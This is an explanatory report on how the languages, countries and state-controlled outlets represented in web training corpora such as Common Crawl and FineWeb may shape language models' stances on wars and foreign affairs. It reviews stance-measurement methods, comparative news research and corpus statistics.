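# How the national and linguistic makeup of training corpora shapes language models' stances on foreign affairs

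## What do corpus, stance and framing mean, and how is a stance measured?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that produce text. A model learns from a training corpus, a very large body of text that comes mostly from the web. Some languages, countries and kinds of news outlet supply far more of that text than others. People increasingly ask chatbots about world events. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) cites a Reuters Institute survey in which 10% of respondents had used a chatbot for news in the previous week. How much does a chatbot's judgement of a war, a border or a foreign government depend on whose writing it learned from?

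Suppose country A shoots down a military aircraft of country B near their common border, killing the crew of two. A's newspapers report that an intruder eleven kilometres inside A's airspace ignored three radio warnings. B's newspapers name the dead and report that a training flight strayed off course in fog and that A fired without warning. A language model is trained on both sets of reports, but on many more of A's, because A is the larger country and its newspapers are free online. Later a user asks the model what happened.

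The lopsided supply could change the facts in the answer, such as how far the aircraft had flown past the border, whether anyone sent a warning, and how many people died. It could also change the framing, which is the choice of facts, words, causes and blame used to present an event. For example, "intruder" and "lost training flight" can describe the same aircraft. It could also change the stance, which is the side an answer takes on a contested matter and how strongly it takes it. An answer might say, for instance, that A was within its rights to fire. Facts, framing and stance do not always change together. An answer can get every fact right and decline to say who was at fault, but still favor A by opening with the radio warnings and leaving out the fog.

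Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, define a stance as consistency in supporting or opposing something, so one answer is not enough to establish it. They prefer "stance" to "bias" because people tend to hear "bias" as a fault that needs correcting. Some stances are welcome. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *IssueBench*, give the example of domestic violence, which hardly anyone wants a model to promote however the user phrases the request. A model that always calls a particular invasion illegal also has a stance, whether or not that is a defect.

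### From corpus to chatbot

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a model's training. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the actual next token becomes a little more probable. The procedure does not specify which newspapers are reliable. If "intruder" follows "air defences shot down an" more often than "unarmed plane" does, the model learns to give "intruder" a higher probability.

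A base model is a model that has only been pretrained. It continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Given a headline in the style of B's press, it will probably write the rest of the article in that style.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, usually with example conversations and then with feedback on which of two answers is better. For OLMo 3, a model with openly available training data, Ceron and colleagues list 4.05 terabytes of text for the main part of pretraining, 180 gigabytes of more carefully filtered text for its final stretch, 3 gigabytes of example dialogues, and 810 megabytes of preferred and rejected answers. The two post-training datasets are small but directly affect how the assistant replies, and researchers disagree about which stage the slant comes from.

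The query language is the language in which the user asks the question. The same model handles every query language, but a question in Arabic makes the model likely to continue in Arabic, and perhaps to repeat what Arabic-language sources tend to report. Much of the research relies on varying the query language, because commercial developers keep their corpora secret but any outsider can ask the same question in two languages and compare the answers.

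### Three meanings of "national makeup"

The national makeup of a corpus can refer to the language of the text, the country of the outlet that published it, or whoever controls that outlet.

Language is the easiest to count, but it is a poor guide to the country a text comes from. A page in Spanish may come from Madrid, Havana or Buenos Aires. According to *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT* (Steinert and Kazenwadel, 2025), about 9 million people speak Hebrew and about 380 million speak Arabic. A Hebrew news report on an air strike in Gaza very likely comes from Israel, while an Arabic one may come from Gaza, Cairo, Riyadh or Rabat, whose governments have quite different relations with Israel.

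Researchers handle the mismatch between languages and countries in different ways. In *State media control influences large language models* (Nature, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues limit their cross-country comparison to 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their language's speakers. This ties each language more closely to one government but excludes Spanish and Arabic. Chupilkin covers 197 countries and territories by assigning each the average score of its official languages, so every country assigned only Spanish gets the same score, regardless of its government's stance on Russia.

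The outlet alone is not enough to tell who decided what it printed. A state may pay for a public broadcaster without setting its editorial line, and a commercial newspaper may print what a ministry wrote. Waight and colleagues use the term state-coordinated media for news text that the Chinese state scripts or curates, whichever outlet prints it. When they searched an open Chinese-language corpus for documents that overlapped heavily with such text, only 12% of the matches came from a known government or news site, so counting web addresses would have missed most of them.

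A language community does not have a fixed political side, either. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) tested models that developers had adapted for Ukrainian or Russian speakers and found that the intended audience did not reliably predict which models resisted Russian wartime narratives.

### Four ways to measure a stance

**Agreement scales** come from opinion surveys. The researcher writes statements and asks the model how far it agrees with each. Chupilkin used ten pairs about the war in Ukraine, each with one statement that favours Russia's case and one that favours Ukraine's. In one pair, the first attributes the 2022 invasion mainly to Russian security concerns and the second to a wish to dominate Ukraine. The score for a language is a difference:

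balance = average agreement with the pro-Russian statements − average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements

The score runs from −100 to 100. A model whose agreement averages 30 with the pro-Russian statements and 75 with the pro-Ukrainian ones scores −45 (30 − 75). Statements from both sides are used so that a general tendency to agree doesn't distort the score. If a model tends to agree with whatever it reads, and this adds ten points to both averages, the difference stays the same.

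One weakness of this measure is that somebody has to choose the statements, and Chupilkin's ten topics are not a random sample of what people argue about. A score of zero also doesn't show that a model is fair or accurate, because the labels record which side a statement helps, not whether it is true. In addition, a model that understands a language poorly may give answers near the middle of the scale on every statement, which pulls its balance towards zero. If the model leans towards Ukraine in most languages, its answers in the language it understands worst will then look comparatively friendly to Russia.

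**Forced choice** makes the model pick a country. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, wrote 79 short scenarios with blanks for two country names, among them a close relative of the shoot-down above, and asked which country had acted more justifiably, A or B. They did not wait for a written reply. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so they read off the probabilities of "A" and "B" and took the log-odds:

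log-odds = ln P(A) − ln P(B)

Zero means the two answers are equally likely. A value of +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 for A, or 73% against 27% if no other answer is possible, and +3 means odds of about 20 to 1.

Models often choose an option because of its position, so Bladon and Bent ran every pair in both orders. If *s* is the model's real preference for a country and *p* is the effect of being listed first, one order yields *s* + *p* and the other *s* − *p*, so their average is *s*. They also asked which country had acted *less* justifiably. The answer should reverse if the model has a real preference, but not if it is merely drawn to a country's name. Their main analysis keeps only the 31 scenarios where the answer reversed in at least 70% of model-language combinations.

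This method works on base models, so it can be used to compare a model before and after post-training. But the model has to give "A" and "B" enough probability for the comparison to be meaningful. In the base version of Mistral 7B, a French model, the two letters had a combined probability of 0.0004, so the ratio between them is weak evidence of a preference. Bladon and Bent concede more generally that a base model may look neutral because the test failed to bring out its preference. For post-trained models, *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token probabilities heavily misrepresent what the models go on to write, especially on sensitive topics, where they may refuse to answer.

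**Free answers** are closer to what users see. Waight and colleagues asked a model the same political questions in Chinese and in English, then translated each pair of answers into one language. Nine research assistants, who didn't know which language each answer had been prompted in, chose the answer that reflected better on the Chinese government. If query language made no difference, they would choose the Chinese-prompted answer about half the time, as they did for control questions unrelated to China. For larger sets, the researchers used a model judge, a language model that makes the same choice, and showed it every pair once in each language.

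The result is a win rate, which shows how often one answer is more favourable but not by how much. A judge might prefer one answer nine times in ten because of a single warmer adjective. Röttger and colleagues measure the strength of a stance with a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con", plus a separate class for refusals. Both methods combine facts, framing and stance into a single verdict, so an answer about the shoot-down could be judged more favourable to A because it sided with A or because it left out the fog.

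Asking for **numbers** avoids the argument over tone. Steinert and Kazenwadel asked GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, how many people had died in particular air strikes, using both the attacker's language and the targeted group's, and repeated each question to see how much the figure varied. A death toll depends less on the exact wording of the question than an opinion does, but it is a factual claim, from which a stance can at best be inferred. The model often confused one strike with a more famous one or seemed to give a running total for the whole conflict, and its tolls in both languages exceeded those in Arabic news reports. It sometimes denied that the strike had happened, and averaging its figures leaves those denials out.

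### What can pass for a stance

Translation is the first possible source of error, because so many of these studies compare languages. Chupilkin used automatic translation with automatic checks. Bladon and Bent had Claude translate their scenarios, with the Chinese in the style of Xinhua, the state news agency. This style produces natural news prose, but a model trained on a lot of Xinhua text might respond to the style as well as to the events.

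Small wording changes within one language can shift a model's answers, so a loose translation could shift them too. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 propositions. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" the proposition moved its overall result further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test. A difference between Hebrew and Arabic answers therefore means little until we know how much the answers differ between two Hebrew wordings. To account for this, Ceron and colleagues test each statement in 72 versions, some negated or reversed, and sample 30 answers to each.

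The format of the question matters at least as much. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues found that ten of twelve earlier studies using the Political Compass Test forced the model to choose one of the four options. When they dropped the instruction to choose, four of their ten models never picked an option. They then asked two models to write short opinion pieces on the same propositions. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 propositions in multiple choice but mostly disagreed with them in prose, and Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any proposition. This pattern seems to reflect a tendency to agree in multiple choice at least as much as political views, which is a good reason to pair each statement with its opposite.

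The measured stance also depends on how researchers treat replies that don't pick an option. In a sample of 100 such replies, only 6% were outright refusals, while 63% argued both sides, so discarding them removes the most balanced answers. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) instead divides each unusable reply equally among the options, which pushes the score towards neutral. If a model declines to choose more often in one language than in another, either method can produce a difference between the languages' scores.

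Order effects can be large. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 chose the same answer slot up to 92% of the time. Averaging over both orders removes most of this effect. A model judge's own slant is harder to remove, because a judge trained mainly on A's newspapers may mistake A's framing for plain description. The usual remedy is to compare the judge's decisions with people's. Waight and colleagues had three assistants label a sample of pairs and used the labels to correct the judge's results, which barely changed.

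Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues concluded that researchers should make local claims, about a given model in a given use, and test them with many wordings. The models they tested all date from 2023, and they thought it plausible that later ones would be steadier. Follow-up work partly supports these views. Röttger and colleagues built *IssueBench* from real requests for writing help. Its 2.49 million prompts combine 212 issues, each in three framings, with 3,916 templates. When the issues were worded neutrally, each of the eight models tested took the same position in at least half its answers on more than 70% of them, though that position was often neutrality. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), every model reversed its position at least once under simple paraphrasing, but reversals were fairly rare.

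The measured stance still depends on how the answer is read. Shen and colleagues compared first-token probabilities, whole-answer likelihoods and free-text answers. They found that all three shifted with prompt style and option order, and were only weakly related to the actions a model favoured in concrete situations. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) reports that models appear less like human respondents when they give short categorical answers than when they reason before answering.

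Didenko and colleagues tested twenty models on cultural values, eleven of them in both English and Russian. Scores could move by more than a fifth of the scale while the models' ranking remained stable. This is a reason to trust comparisons between models on one test more than any single score. A stable ranking is less useful for comparing languages, because if asking in Russian shifted every model's score by the same amount in the same direction, the ranking would not change.

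## How does foreign news differ between countries' media?

Media researchers have compared countries' news since the 1960s. They found that journalists in different countries cover many of the same places, but often disagree about who attacked whom and whose suffering to emphasize. Because of these differences, it may matter whose newspapers a language model learns from. Applying these findings about news to language models is an inference, however, because a training corpus also contains encyclopedias, forums and shop pages, and because training could weaken or strengthen those differences.

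### Which countries get into the news

Much of this research goes back to *The Structure of Foreign News* (Galtung and Ruge, 1965), which examined how events become news. Galtung and Ruge expected eight factors to apply in any culture. An event is more likely to become news if it unfolds between one issue of the paper and the next, if it is large, if its meaning is clear, if readers can relate to it, if it fits what they expect, if it is still surprising, if it is already in the news, and if it balances the rest of the page.

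Galtung and Ruge added four factors they thought important, at least in the north-western corner of the world: elite nations, elite people, named individuals and bad outcomes. They guessed that Soviet papers might prefer good news and social forces when writing about their own country, but called such guesses very speculative.

If each factor is either present or absent, an event scores between 0 and 12. Galtung and Ruge proposed that events with higher scores are more likely to be reported, and that an event weak on one factor has to make up for it on another. For example, a village festival in a neighbouring country might get a paragraph, while the same festival in a distant, poor country would need a president's visit or a fire to be covered. They also expected each reporter, agency editor and newspaper editor who handled a story to repeat the selection and to exaggerate whatever made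 the story newsworthy.

To test some of this, they collected 1,262 cuttings about crises in the Congo, Cuba and Cyprus from four Norwegian newspapers. In the Congo crisis, 47% of news items mentioned a Congolese top leader and only 15% a Belgian one, while ordinary Congolese and ordinary Belgians appeared about equally often (30% and 35%). This fits the idea that newspapers cover a distant people mainly through its leaders. The Cuban crisis fits less well, since 24% of the items mentioned ordinary Cubans and only 6% ordinary Americans.

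Galtung and Ruge estimated that four foreign news agencies (Associated Press, United Press International, Reuters and Agence France-Presse) supplied about 87% of everything the Norwegian papers printed on the three crises. The papers' own correspondents accounted for between 1% and 7% of the news items. Norwegian text about Cyprus therefore often began as an agency report in English or French. This may be the study's most useful result for research on corpora, because it means the language of a text doesn't always indicate where the text originated.

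In 1974 a critique called *International News* objected that most tests of the theory neglected data from outside the media, and that the theory as a whole might be impossible to disprove. Both points seem right. Researchers can't tell from published stories alone which events editors passed over. And if strength on one factor can always make up for weakness on another, almost any published story fits the theory.

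Later researchers counted how often countries appear in the news and looked for characteristics that predict this coverage. In *Homogeneity Around the World*, Wu compared developed and developing countries and found that trade volume was the dominant predictor. The presence of news agencies also predicted coverage in both groups. Population and distance mattered only in developing countries, and GDP only in developed ones.

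Grasland (2019), in *International news flow theory revisited through a space–time interaction model*, used a version of the gravity model, whose name comes from physics. He applied it to 320,000 international stories that 31 daily newspapers published in 2015. In its simplest form, such a model is

coverage of country *j* in country *i* = *k* × (size of *j*)^*a* ÷ (distance between *i* and *j*)^*b*

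where the researcher estimates *k*, *a* and *b* from the data. If *b* were 1, a country twice as far away would get half the coverage, other things being equal. Exceptional events can override the usual pattern for a week or more and bring small, poor and remote countries into newspapers everywhere.

Foreign news seems to follow much the same pattern across languages. *The group-sphere model of international news flow* followed news sites in 11 countries and 10 languages for three years. In all of them, a foreign country's prominence depended on its own traits, its current events, and its ties to the reporting country. Guo and Vargo's *Predictors of International News Flow* studied news websites from 67 countries and found that structural factors predicted which countries got attention and which countries' media influenced what the others covered.

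More trade with a country does not always lead to more coverage of it, though. Golan and Wanta studied how US newscasts treated all 138 elections between January 1998 and May 2000. Countries that traded little with the United States were more likely to get coverage, as were countries with nuclear arms and those in regions with conflicts. American editors apparently cared more about possible threats than about trading partners.

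The agencies' dominance also caused a diplomatic dispute. In the 1970s the governments of many newly independent countries complained at UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, that a few Western agencies decided what the world read about them, and often what they read about their own neighbours. They called for a New World Information and Communication Order, and in 1980 a commission under the Irish statesman Seán MacBride backed much of their complaint. Western governments and publishers replied that the plan would give governments a pretext for controlling journalists. The United States left UNESCO at the end of 1984 and Britain a year later, both partly because of this dispute. Each side had a point, since Galtung and Ruge's 87% shows how dependent a small country's press could be, and many of the governments that wanted a fairer flow of news abroad censored it at home.

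### How countries organise their journalism

Hallin and Mancini (2004), in *Comparing Media Systems*, compared 18 countries in Western Europe and North America on four dimensions:

- the newspaper market, and above all whether a mass-circulation press developed (in 2000, Norwegians bought 720 papers per 1,000 adults and Greeks 78)
- political parallelism, or how closely the media mirror the country's political divisions
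- journalistic professionalism, or how far journalists work to standards of their own
- the role of the state as owner, funder and regulator

They then grouped the countries under three models.

| | Polarized Pluralist | Democratic Corporatist | Liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | France, Greece, Italy, Portugal, Spain | Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland | Britain, Canada, Ireland, United States |
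| Newspaper market | Small, with elite readers | Large | Medium, commercial |
| Political parallelism | High, with much commentary | Historically high, now moderate | Low, except in the British press |
| Professionalism | Weaker | Strong, formally organised | Strong, less formally organised |
| Role of the state | Strong | Strong, with protection for press freedom | Limited, except for British and Irish public broadcasting |

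Hallin and Mancini call these ideal types, which real countries fit only roughly. France and Britain, for example, are both mixed cases.

Hallin and Mancini's models describe how media relate to politics at home, so they can't be used to predict which side a newspaper will take in a foreign war. They do help in estimating how many newspapers one would have to read to get a country's range of opinion, because in some countries each outlet tries to balance different views, while in others the variety comes from outlets with different politics. Hallin and Mancini place four German papers from left to right: the *Frankfurter Rundschau*, the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, the *Frankfurter Allgemeine* and *Die Welt*. If a web crawler could reach only one of the four because the others charged for access, the corpus would contain plenty of German news but only part of the range of German opinion.

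Critics complained that the book covered a narrow range of countries, while other scholars tried to fit their own countries into it. Hallin and Mancini had warned in 2004 that the models would need considerable adaptation elsewhere. Their 2012 reply, in *Comparing Media Systems Beyond the Western World*, went further and said that the models are specific to the countries they were drawn from. Poland fits tolerably well, somewhere between Polarized Pluralist and Liberal. The contributor on South Africa called that country a "square peg", and the editors wrote that trying to fit China would be "silly". The four dimensions apply more widely than the models, because one can ask about the role of the state anywhere, though political parallelism needs a new meaning in a country without competing parties.

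Media systems also change. Hallin (2020), in *Comparative Research, System Change, and the Complexity of Media Systems*, gives the extreme case of Venezuela, which went within a couple of decades from commercial media close to rival elites, to a polarised populist system, to an authoritarian one. A corpus that pools Venezuelan news from the whole period mixes three systems under one country's name. Reviewing ten years of follow-up research, Hallin and Mancini also thought that scholars had relied too much on quantitative measures, which are poorly suited to systems this changeable.

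### Why two newspapers describe one event differently

In 1990 the American political scientist Lance Bennett proposed that journalists "index" their coverage to the range of opinion among their own country's leading politicians. As Hallin summarises the idea, Western news media may passively reflect elite views when elites agree, but become open to a much wider range of views when elites disagree. In the earlier example, country A shoots down country B's aircraft. If B's government and opposition both condemn A, B's reporters will hear little else, because they get much of their material from politicians. If the opposition asks why the crew was flying in fog, the papers will report that question too. Political parties probably agree about foreign enemies more often than about taxes, so even a free press may cover foreign affairs rather uniformly.

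Another mechanism is domestication, media scholars' term for retelling foreign events to suit readers at home. Galtung and Ruge anticipated part of this idea when they argued that an event in a culturally distant place can still become news if it has consequences for the reader. A newspaper in a third country, C, might open with C's national airline rerouting flights around the border, or with the factory in C that made the missile. Even if the journalist favours neither A nor B, readers in C get a story about air safety or arms exports that doesn't mention the dead crew until the ninth paragraph.

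Governments can also control coverage directly. In France under Charles de Gaulle, the Ministry of Information formally controlled broadcasting until 1964, according to Hallin and Mancini. The BBC is also a public broadcaster, but it has a strong tradition of leaving broadcasting to professionals. Russia has gone much further than de Gaulle did. *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (Mohanty, Sabadyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that within 48 hours of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, the authorities banned media in Russia from calling it a "war". Under such a rule, reporters can still cover a battle, but only as part of a "special military operation".

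### Ukraine and Gaza in several countries' news

Mohanty and colleagues collected 246,229 articles about the war in Ukraine, published from February 2022 to August 2024 by eleven outlets in Russia, Ukraine, the United States, Britain and China. A quarter of the articles are in Russian or Chinese and the rest are in English. The researchers translated the Russian and Chinese articles into English, then used a language model to label each article's topics and the stance of sentences towards particular people and countries.

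Security was the leading topic in every outlet. Economic topics were most common in the Chinese outlets and the *Financial Times*, and explicitly moral arguments were rare everywhere. The outlets differed more in stance than in topic. Between the first 15 days of the war and the last 15 days of data collection, Russian coverage of Ukraine went from mildly negative to overwhelmingly hostile, while American coverage became more supportive. Chinese coverage moved from mildly favourable to mildly critical, and British coverage became more variable.

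The researchers also extracted and compared individual claims about particular events, and found that outlets on opposite sides rarely rebutted each other. After the killings in Bucha, for instance, the Russian agency TASS reported testimony from residents who accused Ukrainian nationalists of torture. The Ukrainian site *Censor.net* reported that eyewitnesses described systematic killing by the Russian army. Neither passage mentions the other side's version, so someone who read only one of them would not know that the events were disputed.

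Mohanty and colleagues call these analyses exploratory, with good reason. CNN alone represents the United States and the *Financial Times* alone represents Britain, while about two thirds of the articles come from three Russian outlets. The last 15 days fell during Ukraine's offensive in the Russian region of Kursk, so some of the change in stance may reflect that event rather than a lasting shift. The labels are also imperfect. On a sample of 150 sentences, two human annotators agreed with each other 86% of the time, but with the model only 70% to 73% of the time.

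*Beyond the Battlefield* (Kaur and Arora, 2025) analyzes about 22,000 articles on the Gaza war from October 2023 to February 2024. About 9,500 came from American outlets, 8,000 from British outlets and 4,000 from Middle Eastern outlets. The study excluded Israeli and Palestinian media to focus on how outsiders covered the war. A program parsed sentences about attacks and labeled the assailant and victim in each. Terms associated with Hamas appeared as the assailant more often than Israel did in American and British coverage, but less often in Middle Eastern coverage.

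Kaur and Arora then had a language model search a sample of 9,000 articles, split equally between the regions, for passages that presented someone as a victim. In the Middle Eastern articles, these passages were mostly about Palestinians. The American and British articles more often presented Jewish people, Israeli citizens and hostages as victims. In passages about ordinary people, the word "Palestinian" appeared 54 times in the Middle Eastern sample, 8 times in the American and 9 times in the British.

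All these sources were in English, which makes the study especially relevant to training corpora. It shows that an outlet's country can matter a great deal even when the language stays the same. Sorting the articles by language would have missed these differences. The regional grouping is crude, however. Its "Middle East" category combines the Saudi paper *Arab News* with Hezbollah's channel Al-Manar, although Saudi Arabia had long been hostile to Hezbollah. The figures also describe only what outlets published, not which account of a given attack was correct.

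Both studies use software to read more articles than people could, so their results may depend on which program they chose. *An evaluation of LLMs for political bias in Western media* (Chandra, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave the same BBC and *Guardian* articles about the two wars to three programs to label as left, right or centre. DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, consistently leaned towards the label "left", while Google's Gemini and an older classifier stayed nearer the centre. Counting who appears as the attacker in a sentence is probably safer than rating political leaning, because it requires less interpretation by the software.

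### Measuring who controls the press

Studies of language models use two existing measures of media control, one for countries and one for outlets. For countries, they use the World Press Freedom Index, which Reporters Without Borders, a press-freedom organisation based in Paris, publishes every year for 180 countries and territories. Since 2022 the index has scored each from 0 to 100 on five indicators: politics, law, economics, society and culture, and the safety of journalists. The scores combine a count of abuses against journalists with answers to a questionnaire sent to journalists, researchers, human rights defenders and other specialists.

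Critics object that the index relies on the opinions of a limited number of experts whom the public can't identify. India's government, an interested party, rejected the country's low rank in 2022 because of the small sample and what it called an opaque method. Reporters Without Borders also advises caution when comparing scores from before and after it changed its method in 2022. The index is also of limited use for studying foreign news because it measures the conditions journalists work in, not what they write. For example, Mexico scores badly largely because gangs and corrupt officials attack reporters, which is a poor guide to how Mexican papers cover Ukraine.

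State Media Monitor is a database that sorts individual media companies into seven categories based on their funding, their ownership and governance, and who controls their editorial line (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026, *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*). In three categories, the state controls what the outlet publishes: fully state-controlled media, captured public media and captured private media. In the other four, the outlet sets its own editorial line, and the categories differ in whether the state funds the outlet, manages it, does both or does neither.

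Li and colleagues merge the seven categories into two groups, controlled and independent. This makes large comparisons easier but gives very different outlets the same label. The fully state-controlled category includes China's Xinhua news agency, Qatar's Al Jazeera and, since 2025, the US Agency for Global Media, whose outlets include Voice of America.

Li and colleagues found 15.7 million English-language pages from American state media in web data. They count 58.3% of these pages as controlled, but the figure would have been zero with the 2024 labels, which predate the American reclassification. The text of the pages had not changed. Many of them are years older than the new label, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that applying the 2025 labels to pages from as early as 2013 has limitations. Labelling by outlet also misses the state-coordinated text that commercial newspapers print.

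### What to expect in text from different languages

If the findings about news also hold for the news in training corpora, four things should follow, and researchers could check each without running a language model.

1. News in most languages should mention many of the same powerful countries most often, with some extra attention to each country's neighbours and trading partners. One could rank countries by how often they appear in each language's news. If the rankings had little in common, the prediction would be wrong.

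2. Blame should differ more than attention does. In news about a war between two countries, each side's outlets should put the other side in the role of attacker more often. The difference between languages should be clearest where each language belongs mainly to one country. In English, Arabic or Spanish, outlets from different countries may partly cancel each other out.

3. Outlets under one state's control should resemble each other more closely than independent outlets do, with more shared passages and a narrower range of framings. Indexing can also make coverage uniform, but that kind of uniformity should loosen when a country's politicians start to disagree in public. If the coverage stays uniform through an open political split, direct control is the likelier explanation.

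4. Most disagreement should take the form of omission and different attribution, not denial. Pairs of articles about the same event should seldom contain a claim and its explicit rebuttal. In the case of the aircraft, A's newspapers would rarely deny that there was fog. They would just mention it less often than B's.

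## Whose languages and outlets are in the training text?

Disagreements between newspapers can affect a language model only if the articles reach its training corpus. That depends on which pages a crawler fetches and which of them survive filtering. Because commercial corpora are secret, researchers mostly study open ones, and most of those start from the same archive.

### From web page to corpus

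The archive belongs to Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that has collected web pages since 2008 and makes them available for free. It publishes a new crawl about once a month, and the October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion pages. A 2024 Mozilla Foundation study found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of the archive.

Even a crawl of that size covers only part of the web, so the crawler has to decide what to fetch first. Common Crawl uses harmonic centrality, which measures how few links separate a site from all the others:

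H(*x*) = sum of 1 ÷ *d*(*y*, *x*) over every other site *y*

Here *d*(*y*, *x*) is the smallest number of links that lead from *y* to *x*. If three sites link directly to a newspaper and four more are two links away, the newspaper scores 3 + 4 × ½ = 5. A newspaper that large sites link to ranks higher in the queue than a provincial one that only its neighbours link to. Sites tend to link to others in their own language, so this ranking probably favours languages that have a large, well-connected web.

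The crawler also reads each site's robots.txt, a file in which the owner lists the crawlers that should stay away, and obeys it.

Next, software extracts the text and predicts its language. Common Crawl uses a detector, CLD2, that can identify 160 languages and report up to three per page. Corpus builders often run their own detector and set a minimum score. FineWeb, an English corpus that the company Hugging Face built from Common Crawl, keeps a page only if its detector scores English at 0.65 or higher.

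Language detectors make more mistakes with small languages. In FineWeb-2, the companion corpus for other languages, Li and colleagues report 823,000 pages labelled as Narom, a language of a few thousand people in Malaysian Borneo, but only 166,000 labelled as Uyghur, which has millions of speakers. Most of the "Narom" pages are presumably in some other language. To make such errors easier to find, Common Crawl and its partners released *CommonLID* (2026), a test set of more than 350,000 lines of web text in 109 languages, labelled by volunteers.

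Quality filters then use simple rules about punctuation, line length and repetition to discard pages that look like spam, lists or broken text. A news agency report probably passes most of these rules because it consists of complete sentences in standard spelling, but a forum thread in dialect may not.

The last step is removing duplicates. FineWeb removes them within each monthly crawl but not between crawls, because models trained on a fully deduplicated corpus performed worse. An article that stays online can therefore enter the corpus repeatedly. When Li and colleagues counted each web address only once, their collection of English state media articles shrank from 79 million to 21 million, so the average article had appeared almost four times. They checked 3,000 articles with repeated addresses and found that 59% were identical copies, while the others differed slightly in headers, footers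 or layout. This repetition gives more weight to publishers that leave their archives open than to those that move old articles behind a paywall.

### Languages and their speakers

Common Crawl acknowledges that its data has always leaned towards English. In its statistics for recent years, English is the main language of a little over 40% of pages, while Russian, German, Japanese, Chinese, Spanish and French each account for roughly 4% to 6%. These figures count each page once, under the first language the detector reports, regardless of the page's length.

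Many languages are nearly absent from Common Crawl. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* takes its language shares from Common Crawl's official table for August 2026, though the page was compiled automatically and nobody has audited its headline total. Gujarati's roughly 65.5 million native speakers make up about 0.8% of humanity, roughly 60 times the language's 0.0127% share of the crawled pages. Amharic has about 35 million native speakers and 0.0046% of the pages.

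The supply of text in FineWeb-2 remains uneven across languages even after filtering. The table below gives the number of pages per speaker for each language. The speaker figures for Hebrew and Arabic are the ones Steinert and Kazenwadel use, the Chinese figure comes from Voronoi's *Visualizing the Most Used Languages on the Internet*, and the rest are rounded from Ethnologue, a reference work on the world's languages.

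| Language | Pages (millions) | Speakers (millions) | Pages per 100 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 496 | 134 | 370 |
| Russian | 699 | 255 | 274 |
| Hebrew | 14.5 | 9 | 161 |
| Spanish | 441 | 560 | 79 |
| Chinese | 636 | 1,110 | 57 |
| Arabic | 62 | 380 | 16 |
| Bengali | 15.2 | 270 | 6 |
| Hindi | 22.1 | 610 | 4 |

German has about a hundred times as many pages per speaker as Hindi, and Hebrew has about ten times as many as Arabic. These figures show whose writing is over-represented, but a model learns from the total number of pages, and Arabic still has four times as many as Hebrew.

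The imbalance comes partly from the web itself and partly from the crawler, and the split is hard to estimate because estimates of the size of each language's web differ. *www state of multilingualism*, from OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity online, puts English at 20% of all web pages and Chinese at 19%, but Chinese at 2.8% among the million most visited sites. W3Techs, which counts websites instead of pages, put English at 49.5% in August 2026, and its *Distribution of content languages among websites that use HTML5* puts Chinese at 1.0%. If OBDILCI's page estimates are roughly right, Common Crawl misses far more of the Chinese web than of the English one. Much Chinese writing is also in apps such as WeChat, which outside crawlers can't reach.

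Developers can give small languages extra weight during training, but that only repeats the pages they already have. To find new pages, Common Crawl has asked volunteers since October 2024 for addresses of web pages in languages other than English. By September 2025, 67 people had helped add more than 4,700 addresses to the list where its crawler starts. Each address can lead to many pages, so the number of pages added may be larger.

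A web page's country is harder to identify than its language. In Common Crawl's 2025-13 crawl, about 55% of web addresses ended in a generic code such as .com, which doesn't identify a country, and 42% in a country code such as .de. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) used server locations instead to study C4, an English corpus that Google made from a single April 2019 crawl. They estimated that 51% of its pages were on servers in the United States. India, with tens of millions of English speakers, had 3.4% as many pages as the United States. Server location is weak evidence of an author's nationality, since an Indian newspaper may rent American servers. C4 is also now mainly of historical interest.

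### State media in the crawls

Li and colleagues started from known outlets so that they wouldn't have to guess at countries. They matched the companies in State Media Monitor, a database that classifies outlets by who controls them, to 1,183 web addresses. They extracted every page at those addresses from FineWeb and FineWeb-2. After they dropped the countries and languages with the fewest pages, they had 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages.

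Russian outlets have 8.26 million English pages in the collection, second only to American outlets and ahead of Australian (6.67 million) and British ones (6.35 million). Chinese outlets have 2.35 million, fewer than Irish ones. Indian state media are almost absent because they mainly broadcast on radio and television. The counts therefore reflect how much free text each country's outlets put on the web, which can be far out of proportion to the country's size or its broadcasters' audience.

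State media make up only 0.2% to 0.6% of the English pages in any one crawl. The share of those pages that came from controlled outlets rose from 39% in the first crawl of 2013, and 27% in the other crawl that year, to 93% in mid-2025. The share mostly stayed between 30% and 45% until mid-2016. It jumped to about 60% in late 2016, when the number of controlled pages more than doubled and the number of independent ones held steady. It then changed fairly little until a second jump took it to 80% by May 2024.

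The first 2013 crawl has 215 million English pages, of which 0.36% are state media, or about 300,000 pages from controlled outlets and 470,000 from independent ones. The last 2025 crawl has 197 million English pages, of which about 0.19% are state media, or about 350,000 pages from controlled outlets and 21,000 from independent ones. Controlled outlets therefore supplied about as many pages in the last crawl as in the first, while independent outlets supplied about 95% fewer.

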